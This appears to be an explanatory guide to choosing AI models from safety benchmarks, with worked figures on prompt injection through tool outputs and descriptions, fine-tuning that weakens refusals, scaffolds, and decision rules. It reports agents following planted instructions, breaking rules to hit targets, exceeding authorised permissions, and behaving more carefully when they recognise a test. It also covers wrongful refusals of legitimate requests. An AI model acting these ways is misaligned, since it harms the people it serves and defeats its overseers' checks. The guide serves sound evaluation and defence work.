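| AgentDojo | Follows planted instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| InjecAgent | Follows planted instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ODCV-Bench | Breaks rules to reach a target | 24% | 12% | 45% | 67% |

Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it for m rankings of n models, add up each model's ranks to get a total R<sub>i</sub>, and measure how far the totals spread around their mean R̄:

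W = 12 Σ<sub>i</sub> (R<sub>i</sub> − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

If four tests rank three models identically, the models' ranks add up to 4, 8 and 12, and W is 1. If the tests disagree in a way that gives every model a total of 8, W is 0.

Four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25 (1/m, where m is the number of rankings), because some models will do well on several tests by luck. The published W of 0.10 is low even for unrelated rankings, and Li and colleagues' p-value of 0.94 means that random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. W is low partly because ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test barely separated them. But a test that ranked the models in the opposite order from the others would also lower W.

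The AgentDojo results are the most doubtful. They imply that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each carried out the attacker's goal in all of about 250 attacks. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the goal with the right details, so even a fully obedient agent would probably fail sometimes. Inspect Evals measured success rates of 31.4% against GPT-4o and 8.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much older models. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of long computer tasks, GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions 12.6% of the time.

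The likely cause is the word "security". In the original AgentDojo, a "security function" checks whether the attacker's goal has been met, so its average is the attack success rate. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as 1 minus security. If their software kept the original meaning, they instead reported the share of attacks that each model resisted. They apparently used the Inspect Evals version, whose documentation defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then describes the same measure as the attack success rate.

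Li and colleagues defend the 100% rates as a real weakness of capable agents that follow every instruction, and they point to the consistent rankings across workplaces. But the rankings would agree just as well if the scores were reversed in every workplace, so their consistency doesn't rule out the suspected reversal. The high agreement between banking, travel and the other workplaces holds whether or not the scores were reversed.

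Reversing the scores still leaves some odd results. Grok 4.20 would have followed planted instructions 60% of the time on AgentDojo but 2% on InjecAgent, while Llama 4 Maverick would have followed them 8% of the time on AgentDojo but 42% on InjecAgent. Only the code or the raw results can settle how the scores should be read.

The possible error makes a large difference to W. Recalculating W from the rounded published rates gives about 0.15 for the eleven models with complete results. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises it to about 0.45. Much of the increase comes from Grok, which would be the worst of the eleven on all four tests. The other ten models all tie on InjecAgent, so without Grok only three tests can rank them, and W for those three is 0.46. Three unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.33 on average, and 0.46 or more roughly one time in five.

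The published W therefore can't show that rankings fail to carry over, and the recalculated one is too weak to show that they carry over. Some reversals don't depend on AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the safer models on AgentHarm but had the second-highest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the worst on InjecAgent but second best on ODCV-Bench. A bank that wants an assistant to meet sales targets should test for rule-breaking directly, even if the model resists planted instructions well.

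A buyer can often catch a reversed score by looking up a model whose behaviour is known from other tests. If a weak old model appears almost unbreakable and a strong new one fails every time, the buyer should check whether a high score means safer or less safe before using the ranking.

### Does good performance on ordinary tasks predict safety?

Buyers often know how well a model does ordinary work before they know how it responds to attack. BLINDSPOT measured both, and some of its results are below:

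| Model | Unsafe completion rate | Completion rate on legitimate tasks | Wrongful refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 94% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 72% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 97% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 84% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 69% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 61% | 33% |

Across all 13 models, those that completed more legitimate tasks also tended to be safer. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, calculated from the published rates, is 0.67. The worst models both refused harmless requests and carried out prohibited ones, probably because they were bad at working out what the rules allowed.

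This relationship is much less useful for choosing among the safest models. Six of the 13 had unsafe completion rates of 12% or less, and tau among those six is 0.07. A buyer who chose by task performance might have rejected Claude Opus 4.6, which was the second safest of all 13 but completed fewer legitimate tasks than ten of the others.

Zong and colleagues found the opposite relationship in MCP-SafetyBench. Models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks, and no model did well at both. They measured task completion under attack rather than on clean inputs. The type of attack may explain the difference from BLINDSPOT. About three-quarters of the attacks in MCP-SafetyBench came through the tools, for example in altered descriptions, and a model that follows tool descriptions carefully will complete more tasks but also obey more of the attacker's changes. In BLINDSPOT, many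 attacks came from a user who gradually asked for more than the rules allowed, and a better grasp of the rules helps a model resist those.

Knowledge tests are no better as a substitute. Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but attacks in their contest succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

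A good result on one safety test may not predict a good result on another. In Bugaud's repeat with closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 0.7% of harmful requests on average, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.2%. In BLINDSPOT, Haiku had an unsafe completion rate of 41%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 4%. The two tests used different versions of Opus, and Copilot's own safeguards may have lowered both models' compliance rates in Bugaud's test. Still, a buyer who saw only Bugaud's results might have chosen the smaller, cheaper Haiku as nearly as safe as Opus, then found that it did far worse in long tasks with tools.

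### Which parts of a general ranking carry over

A ranking of models is most likely to hold in a new domain when the type of attack and the kind of failure stay the same. The bank can give some weight to a ranking based on instructions planted in office software, especially if the same models lead in several workplaces. It should give much less weight to a ranking based on refusing dangerous questions, because that measures a different failure.

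Large gaps between models are more likely than small ones to carry over to a new domain. A model that fails ten times as often as another on a relevant test is a poor candidate in almost any field, but two models a few points apart could easily swap ranks. Rankings of specialised models need more caution, since the ranks of models fine-tuned for medicine or finance were unstable even when only the judge changed.

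Failure rates don't carry over from general tests to a particular domain. Gemma 3 had compliance rates of 8% and 93% under the same settings, so a bank can't use a general rate to estimate how many fraudulent payments to expect. It can use the general ranking to discard the clearly weak models, but it has to measure the rest on its own tasks, against test attackers with the same goals as its likely real ones.

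## How the deployed system differs from the model that was tested

A test often covers only the model, but the clinic will use the model as part of a larger system. The clinic's software might split a patient's message into smaller questions or connect the model to an appointment calendar. The clinic might also train the model further on its own letters, and the developer may replace the model a few months later. Any of these changes can alter the failure rate, but they put the clinic's original choice in doubt only if they also change how the candidates rank.

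### Scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model that splits up tasks, calls tools and passes text to and from it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from early 2026, alone and inside three scaffolds, on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored evaluations in total. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

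In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use a few simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the original copy may then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

On average, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time on their own, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Gringras decided in advance to treat average changes of less than 2 percentage points as negligible, and the changes with both scaffolds were negligible by that standard. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

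These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | On its own | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

The table omits the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, because it has no valid sycophancy results. On the other three benchmarks it scored 89.6% on its own and 90.4% with map-reduce.

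Kendall's tau between these five models' original ranking and their ranking inside a scaffold is 0.8 for ReAct, 0.2 for map-reduce and about 0.1 for the multi-agent scaffold. In the multi-agent scaffold, the four models below Opus finished within 2 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance. The changes under map-reduce were larger. Llama 4 rose from last place to second, and Opus's lead over the runner-up shrank from 12 points to 2.

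The sharpest contrast was on the sycophancy questions, where a model has to resist agreeing with a user's stated opinion. Under map-reduce, Opus's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions. The average over five models changed by only 0.4 points. Opus dropped from first place to third, and Llama 4 stayed last.

How the models split up the questions may partly explain this. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its smaller questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. When Opus repeated them, it resisted agreeing with the user in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. But Opus might have agreed with the user on those questions anyway.

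Map-reduce also dropped text that the models needed. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, but the calls that answered the parts almost never received the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points. A similar chain built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, also gave each call the original question, and it lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

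The clinic's assistant could lose text in the same way. Suppose a patient asks for a refill and mentions chest tightness. The scaffold might use one model call to identify the drug and another to check whether the refill is due, and neither would address the symptom. Because testing the model on its own can't reveal this fault, the clinic should log what each call receives and check that the symptom reaches the model.

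The instructions inside a scaffold also affect scores. Gringras ran chains of four calls with increasingly forceful instructions to check for bias. With the most forceful version, all six models scored lower on the bias benchmark than they did on their own, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). They more often answered that the passage didn't contain enough information when it did. Only one of the 15 pairs of models changed order, though. A forceful instruction to check for misconceptions raised all six truthfulness scores, and again only one pair changed order. Changing the instructions therefore mostly affected the scores, while splitting up the question also affected the ranking.

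Opus 4.6 built much of the test software, which may have given it an advantage. Excluding Opus, the average loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus. The scaffolds were also simpler than many commercial ones, and none could search outside sources.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

A patient doesn't offer the assistant four possible answers, but many benchmarks do. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

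| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so the judge may account for part of each difference between the two formats' scores. Even so, a clinic shouldn't expect a multiple-choice score to match the failure rate of an assistant that writes its own replies.

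The evidence that format changes the ranking is weaker. In a comparison using only 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, while Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. But Opus also led on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions, by 49.0% to 42.5%, so the apparent reversal may come from the choice of questions.

### How reliable is a single safety score?

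A buyer might hope to avoid these complications by averaging everything into one score. Gringras estimated how well such an average would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind. The measure is the generalizability coefficient, G:

G = V<sub>lasting</sub> / (V<sub>lasting</sub> + V<sub>conditions</sub>)

V<sub>lasting</sub> is the variation in average scores that comes from lasting differences between models. V<sub>conditions</sub> is the variation that comes from each model doing better with some benchmarks or scaffolds than with others. If G is 1, a model's average score relative to the others would stay the same under new conditions. If G is 0, the average gives no information about how the models would compare under new conditions.

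Gringras's estimate was 0.251, meaning that about a quarter of the variation in the models' average scores reflects lasting differences. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, which is almost the whole possible range.

The interval is so wide largely because the calculation excluded Gemini and used only five models. Gringras repeatedly drew five models at random from these five, allowing repeats, and recalculated G each time. About one draw in ten contains at most two different models, which helps explain why the interval reaches zero.

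The interval for G includes both zero, which would make an average safety score useless, and 0.879, which would make it very reliable. A buyer therefore can't cite this study as grounds for approving a model on its average alone. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0.00 when the data Gringras excluded are restored, and the interval still starts at zero in both cases.

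G also doesn't measure the reliability of a single benchmark. A bias test may rank models consistently on bias even if combining it with a refusal test gives an average that ranks them inconsistently. Most of the instability came from different models doing well on different benchmarks, and much less came from the scaffolds. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G only to 0.51.

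Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. Those figures describe how far scores rise or fall for all the models together. A ranking depends on the differences between models, which explained 1.5% of the variation, and on how those differences change with the benchmark (1.9%) or the scaffold (0.5%). A change of scaffold can therefore affect a ranking more than its small average effect suggests, but a change of benchmark usually affects it more.

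### Where the hostile text enters

Connecting a model to tools gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested whether the hiding place affects which model looks safest. They gave 13 models an attacker-controlled tool in the four simulated workplaces of *AgentDojo*. In one condition, the hostile text appeared in the tool's output, which the model reads after using the tool. In the other, the same text appeared in the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding which tool to use.

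The change reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.10. These are the average attack success rates for five of the models:

| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

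A buyer who tested only tool outputs would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash second safest of the 13 models, although it was the most vulnerable to text in descriptions. GPT-4.1's rank changed almost as much in the opposite direction. These two models account for many of the reversals, but 16 of the 55 pairs among the other 11 models also change order.

The study of four agent benchmarks probably reversed its AgentDojo scores. It reported a 100% attack success rate against GPT-5.4, while Sakib and colleagues recorded no successes in 403 attempts through tool outputs. The attacks weren't identical, but a difference this large makes a reversed score more likely.

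For most models, testing only tool outputs missed little risk. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate for tool outputs with the higher of its two rates. The median difference was 1.4 percentage points, but the mean was 9.1, mainly because of large differences for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. A buyer can't know in advance whether a candidate model is one of these exceptions.

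A model's results in some workplaces somewhat predicted its weak point in another. When Sakib and colleagues used results from three workplaces to predict which entry point would be riskier in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time. Always guessing that the tool's output was riskier would have been right at least 60% of the time, so the prediction helps only moderately.

Defences need the same check. In a smaller test with three models in the simulated bank, repeating the user's request reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through descriptions stayed slightly above 50%. A filter that withheld tools from the model stopped both kinds of attack but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

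A bank should test every entry point an outsider can reach. If its own staff wrote all the tools, the tool descriptions may be fairly safe, and the emails the assistant reads matter more. If the assistant uses tools from other companies, the bank should test their descriptions too. Sakib and colleagues used one main family of hostile messages, so other attacks might produce a different ranking.

### Fine-tuning for medicine, law and finance

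A hospital or bank may fine-tune a model on examples from its own field. This can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on subjects such as medicine, law and computer code. They then averaged each model's refusal rate for harmful requests over seven benchmarks. Of the 16 fine-tuned versions, 15 refused less often than the original model:

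| Model | Original | After medical training | After legal training | After training on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 56.5% | 51.9% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | 62.4% | 42.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | Not tested | Not tested | 47.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | Not tested | Not tested | 65.2% |

The two Llama models swapped places in the ranking after medical training but not after legal training. After training on code, Qwen went from last place to first because its refusal rate hardly changed while the other models' rates fell. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 6-point difference between the Llama models after medical training may be chance, though the effect of training on code is less likely to be.

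Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found a more stable order. Paramkusham fine-tuned three very small models for medicine, law and finance, repeating each run with three random seeds, the starting numbers that control chance in training, and then sent the models 200 plainly harmful requests. Gemma 2 failed to refuse 1.5% of the requests before fine-tuning, 11.8% after medical training, 2.2% after legal training and 4.3% after finance training. Llama 3.2's failure rate rose from 8.5% to between 10.2% and 13.3%. TinyLlama refused almost nothing before or after fine-tuning.

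Gemma still had the best safety score of the three models on this measure, but medical training reduced its lead over Llama from 7 points to 1.5. A 1.5-point lead is smaller than the typical variation between seeds, so a clinic could no longer tell which of the two was safer.

The first version of the study reported that Llama failed to refuse about 70% of the harmful requests after legal training, but the correct figure was 10.2%. The grading program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed the many refusals that Llama wrote with a curly one. A buyer should read some of the responses before blaming fine-tuning for a sharp drop in safety.

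General tests can also miss damage in a particular field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts that invited unfair lending, the share of responses that used a protected trait, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The refusal rate on those prompts fell from 8.3% to zero, though the percentages fit a set of 24 prompts, so this drop may represent only two refusals.

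A good score on medical questions also doesn't show that a model is still safe. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

### How far repairs work

Developers can try to restore a model's safety during or after fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues tried three methods for the Llama 3.1 model trained on law. Adjusting the finished model's weights raised its refusal rate from 51.9% to 72.8%, training it against harmful responses raised the rate to 82.8%, and repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint raised it to 93.6%. The last two rates exceed the original model's 80.3%, but the repaired models may also refuse more harmless requests, so a buyer should measure wrongful refusals before accepting one.

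A bank that checked only general refusals would have thought the loan model's repair was complete. After the repair, the model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning. But 83.3% of its responses to the unfair lending prompts still relied on protected traits, compared with 66.7% originally.

None of the three methods that Paramkusham tried made Gemma and Llama safer on average. Mixing general safety examples into the training data raised their failure rate by 9.6 points, perhaps because most of those examples showed helpful answers instead of refusals. Three versions of Gemma trained on finance in this way, differing only in their random seed, failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of the requests. Because copies made by the same method can differ this much, a buyer needs to test the exact copy it will use.

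Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had more success with another repair method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They took the original model's average internal activity (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) on harmful prompts and subtracted its average on harmless ones. The result is a pattern associated with refusing. They then adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen this pattern, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests.

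They tried the method on five published models. The table gives attack success rates for harmful requests in each model's own field, and for GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply:

| Fine-tuned model | Requests in its field, before repair | After repair | GCG attacks, before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% |
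| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.0% | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% |

Wrongful refusals rose by at most 1.3 points. The repair also changed which finance model looked better. Before the repair, Llama was far safer than Gemma on financial requests, and the two were about equally vulnerable to GCG. After it, they were equally safe on financial requests, and Gemma was far safer against GCG. A buyer that plans to repair its model should therefore compare the candidates after repairing them.

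Chhabra and colleagues didn't compare the repaired models with the originals, so their results don't show whether the repair undid all the damage. Both model families are now old. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a clinic that uses a closed model through a developer's service can't apply it.

### Updates, leaked test items and models that recognise a test

Even if the buyer changes nothing, a different model may start answering. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy results because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The service that delivers the model can also affect results. When Gemini 3 Pro answered multiple-choice questions through OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, the grading program couldn't read 3.0% of the answers, compared with 0.6% through Google's Vertex AI. OpenRouter's limit on response length may have cut some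 answers short. The clinic should ask for a fixed, dated version of the model and record which version answers each message.

A new release can be much safer than the one it replaces. OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers get, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

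A newer model can also resist some attacks better and others worse. In the entry-point experiment, no attacks through tool outputs succeeded against GPT-5.4, while more than half succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. But attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 29.4% of the time against GPT-5.4 and only 6.8% against GPT-4.1. A bank that tested only tool outputs before upgrading would have missed this increase.

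Test scores can also improve without any improvement in real use. Once an evaluator publishes test items, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then learn the expected answers. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. Suppose either effect makes a model pass a share q of the items regardless of how it would behave in practice, and the remaining items are typical. Then:

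measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − q)

Suppose model A truly fails on 8% of inputs and model B on 10%. If B was trained on 30% of the test items and passes all of those, its measured failure rate is 7%, and it looks safer than A. Newer models have had more opportunity to learn published test items, so this error tends to favour them.

The clinic can check for leaked items by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If a model does much better on the published items than on the new ones, it may have been trained on the published ones. The clinic should keep its own test messages private and check that its contract prohibits the developer from training on them.

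Test recognition is harder to rule out, because even a new item can look like a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on cases where the model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI advises readers to consider such results alongside its findings on how far the model recognises evaluations. The same caution applies to the 0% result for GPT-6 Astra.

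Replaying the clinic's past messages reduces the problem, provided they pass through its actual software with the usual instructions and attachments. The clinic can also compare the test results with the errors that nurses later find in real drafts. If the assistant misses symptoms in 1% of test messages but 4% of similar real ones, the test understates how often it misses them in use, whatever the reason.

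### When to test again

Some changes require the clinic to retest only the model it already uses. Others could make a rejected model the better choice, so the clinic should retest at least the runner-up as well:

| Change | What to test again | Include the runner-up? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every item in the specification | Yes |
| New service delivering the same model | A sample of all items, including long replies | Only if results change |
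| New instructions | The most serious failures and wrongful refusals | Only if results get worse |
| Scaffold that splits or shortens messages | Every item, using the complete system | Yes |
| New tool or type of attachment | Ordinary use and prompt injection through the new entry point | Yes |
| Fine-tuning or repair | Every item, for each trained copy | Yes, with the same training |
| A serious failure in real use | New items based on that failure | Yes |

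The clinic should also run a small test every month in case something has changed without notice. Suppose the assistant normally fails on 2% of messages. If the clinic sends it 200 test messages a month and investigates whenever it fails on ten or more, it will have a false alarm in less than 1% of months. If the failure rate rises to 7%, each monthly test will have about a 90% chance of detecting the change.

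A test of this size would often miss a rise from 2% to 3% and would almost certainly miss a new failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages. The monthly set should therefore include many messages about emergencies, where a single new failure is enough reason to investigate.

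## Turning the scores into a choice

Suppose the clinic has tested three finalists for its message assistant, running each one inside the clinic's own software. These invented figures are the results:

| Model | Error rate on clean messages | Error rate on degraded messages | Hijack rate | Wrongful refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 3% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| C | 4% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |

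The hijack rate is the share of hostile messages that succeed, for example by getting the assistant to recommend the supplement seller's pills. Model A makes the fewest errors on clean messages, and model C is the hardest to hijack. More testing would make these figures more precise, but the clinic can't tell which model is best until it decides how much each kind of failure matters.

### Discarding models that another beats on every measure

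The clinic can rule out some models before it makes that decision. Suppose a fourth model, D, has rates of 3%, 6%, 3% and 4%. B matches D on clean errors and wrongful refusals and does better on the other two measures, so B is at least as good as D however bad each kind of failure is. Decision theorists say that B dominates D. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three remain.

This rule assumes the table contains everything the clinic cares about, but D might be cheaper, or might run on the clinic's own computers so that no patient data leaves the building. It also assumes the differences are real, but a one-point gap in hijack rates could easily be chance. The rule discards fewer models as the clinic adds measures, because a model needs to be better on only one of them to be kept.

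### Minimum standards

The clinic could set a limit for each type of failure and reject any model that exceeds one. If the limits are a 3% hijack rate, a 6% error rate on degraded messages and a 5% wrongful refusal rate, only B passes. Limits like these are easy to explain to staff, and they rule out a model with a dangerous weakness even if it does routine work well.

But limits make tiny differences decisive. A model with a hijack rate of 3.1% fails however good it is otherwise, while one with 2.9% passes. Limits also don't rank the models that pass, so the clinic may still need another rule. And someone who sets the limits after seeing the results can use them to pick the winner, or can rule out every model by lowering the limit on wrongful refusals from 5% to 3%.

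The clinic should have some certainty that a model meets the limit. If it sent 200 hostile messages to each model, B's 2% rate means four hijacks, and the 95% confidence interval runs up to 5.0%. The clinic therefore can't yet conclude that B meets the 3% limit. If the observed rate stayed at 2%, the clinic would need to send B more than 1,000 hostile messages to reach that conclusion.

The clinic also needs a reason for choosing 3%. One way to set a limit is to base it on current practice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that some leading developers already use. Such a standard is clearly achievable, but it may not be good enough for a particular buyer. The clinic might do better to base its limit on how often its nurses make each mistake without an assistant.

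### Lowest expected loss

To weigh one failure against another, the clinic can give each a cost and choose the model with the lowest expected loss, which is the average total cost over many messages. Suppose it counts an ordinary error as 1, a wrongful refusal as 0.2 and a hijack as 200. Of every 1,000 messages, suppose 99 are degraded, h are hostile and the rest are clean. For a model with error rates e<sub>clean</sub> and e<sub>degraded</sub>, hijack rate q and wrongful refusal rate r, the loss per 1,000 messages is:

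loss = (901 − h) × e<sub>clean</sub> + 99 × e<sub>degraded</sub> + 200 × h × q + 0.2 × (1,000 − h) × r

With one hostile message per 1,000, B makes 27 errors on the 900 clean messages and about 5 on the 99 degraded ones. It wrongly refuses about 40 messages, at a total cost of 8, and its 2% chance of being hijacked costs 4 on average. The total is about 44. The same sum for each model at three rates of attack gives:

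| Hostile messages per 1,000 | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 40 | 61 | A |
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 62 | B |
| 10 | 228 | 80 | 70 | C |

Each model is the best choice at one of these rates, even though the test results don't change. A has the lowest loss when fewer than about 0.75 in 1,000 messages are hostile, B when between 0.75 and 7 are, and C when more than 7 are. At 100 messages a day, the clinic's best choice is A if attackers write less than about once every 13 days, C if they write more than about five times a week, and B in between.

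The clinic needs to know only the range its attack rate falls in. If it is unsure, it should average its estimates, weighted by their probabilities, because the loss rises in a straight line with the number of attacks. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance of 0.1 hostile messages per 1,000 and a 10% chance of 10 per 1,000. The average is 1.09, so B is the best choice, even though A would probably turn out better.

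The choice depends on the number of hostile messages per 1,000 multiplied by the cost of a hijack. A is best if the product is below about 150, B if it is between 150 and 1,400, and C if it is higher. If a hijack cost 2,000 instead of 200, A would be best only if fewer than about one message in 13,000 were hostile.

The clinic should estimate the cost of an ordinary error just as carefully. If one error in 100 is a missed emergency that costs 500, and the rest cost 1, the average error costs about 6. A would then remain the best choice up to about 2.6 hostile messages per 1,000, instead of 0.75, because it makes the fewest errors overall. This assumes that missed emergencies make up the same share of every model's errors, which the clinic should check by counting them separately.

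A model can pass the earlier rule and still never be the best choice. If B's hijack rate were 7% instead of 2%, neither A nor C would dominate it. But with these costs, at least one of them would have a lower expected loss than B at any given rate of attack.

Under expected loss, 200 small errors are as bad as one hijack. A large hospital group can reasonably average its losses this way. A small clinic that might have to close after one serious breach could sensibly give more weight to avoiding one, either by assigning a larger loss to a hijack or by requiring models to meet a minimum standard.

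### Best worst case

A clinic that can't estimate the attack rate could compare the models by their highest loss across the rates it considers possible. For the three rates in the table, the highest losses are 228 for A, 80 for B and 70 for C, so the clinic would choose C.

This rule avoids estimating probabilities, but its result depends on what the clinic treats as the worst case. If that were one hostile message per 1,000, the choice would be B. The rule also leaves out losses under ordinary conditions. If attacks were rare, C would cause about twice as much loss as A, because it makes more errors and refuses one in ten harmless messages.

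A milder version compares each model's largest regret, where regret is the difference between the model's loss and the lowest loss among the candidates in the same conditions. A's largest regret is 157, under heavy attack, and C's is 31, when attacks are rare. B's is about 10, so B is the choice under this rule. The rule suits a clinic that cares more about avoiding a badly wrong choice than about making the best possible one.

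Adding a candidate model can change how this rule ranks the others, because regret depends on the best model available. This never happens when models are ranked by expected loss.

### Choosing none

Every rule should allow the clinic to reject all the candidates. Suppose that when nurses write every reply themselves, their errors and delays total 50 per 1,000 messages on the same scale, including errors made when an attacker fools a nurse. C's total would be 61 even without attacks, so the clinic should never choose it. A is still best up to 0.75 hostile messages per 1,000, B is best from there to about 2.5, and beyond that the nurses do better on their own.

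If the clinic had compared only the models, it would have bought C because of heavy attacks, even though C would have made matters worse than having no assistant. A ranking can't show this, because some model always comes first.

The clinic can also use a model for only part of the work. If most hostile text arrives in attachments, the clinic could let the assistant draft replies to messages without attachments and leave the rest to the nurses. It would then need to recalculate the losses for only the messages without attachments.

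### Probability and severity

The choice between A, B and C depends on how often attacks occur, but a robustness test only measures how often a model fails when attacked. Contests don't show how often attacks occur in actual use either, because their participants attack the models to win prizes.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. Engineers usually describe a risk by its probability and the severity of its consequences. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly or only report the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. They classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative.

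They suggest a simple correction for probability:

estimated frequency of failure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on hate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations, which makes the estimated number of failures about six times as high. The clinic can't use these frequencies, because people who write to a clinic ask for different things. The estimate also leaves out severity, and one harmful reply about self-harm may be far worse than six hateful ones.

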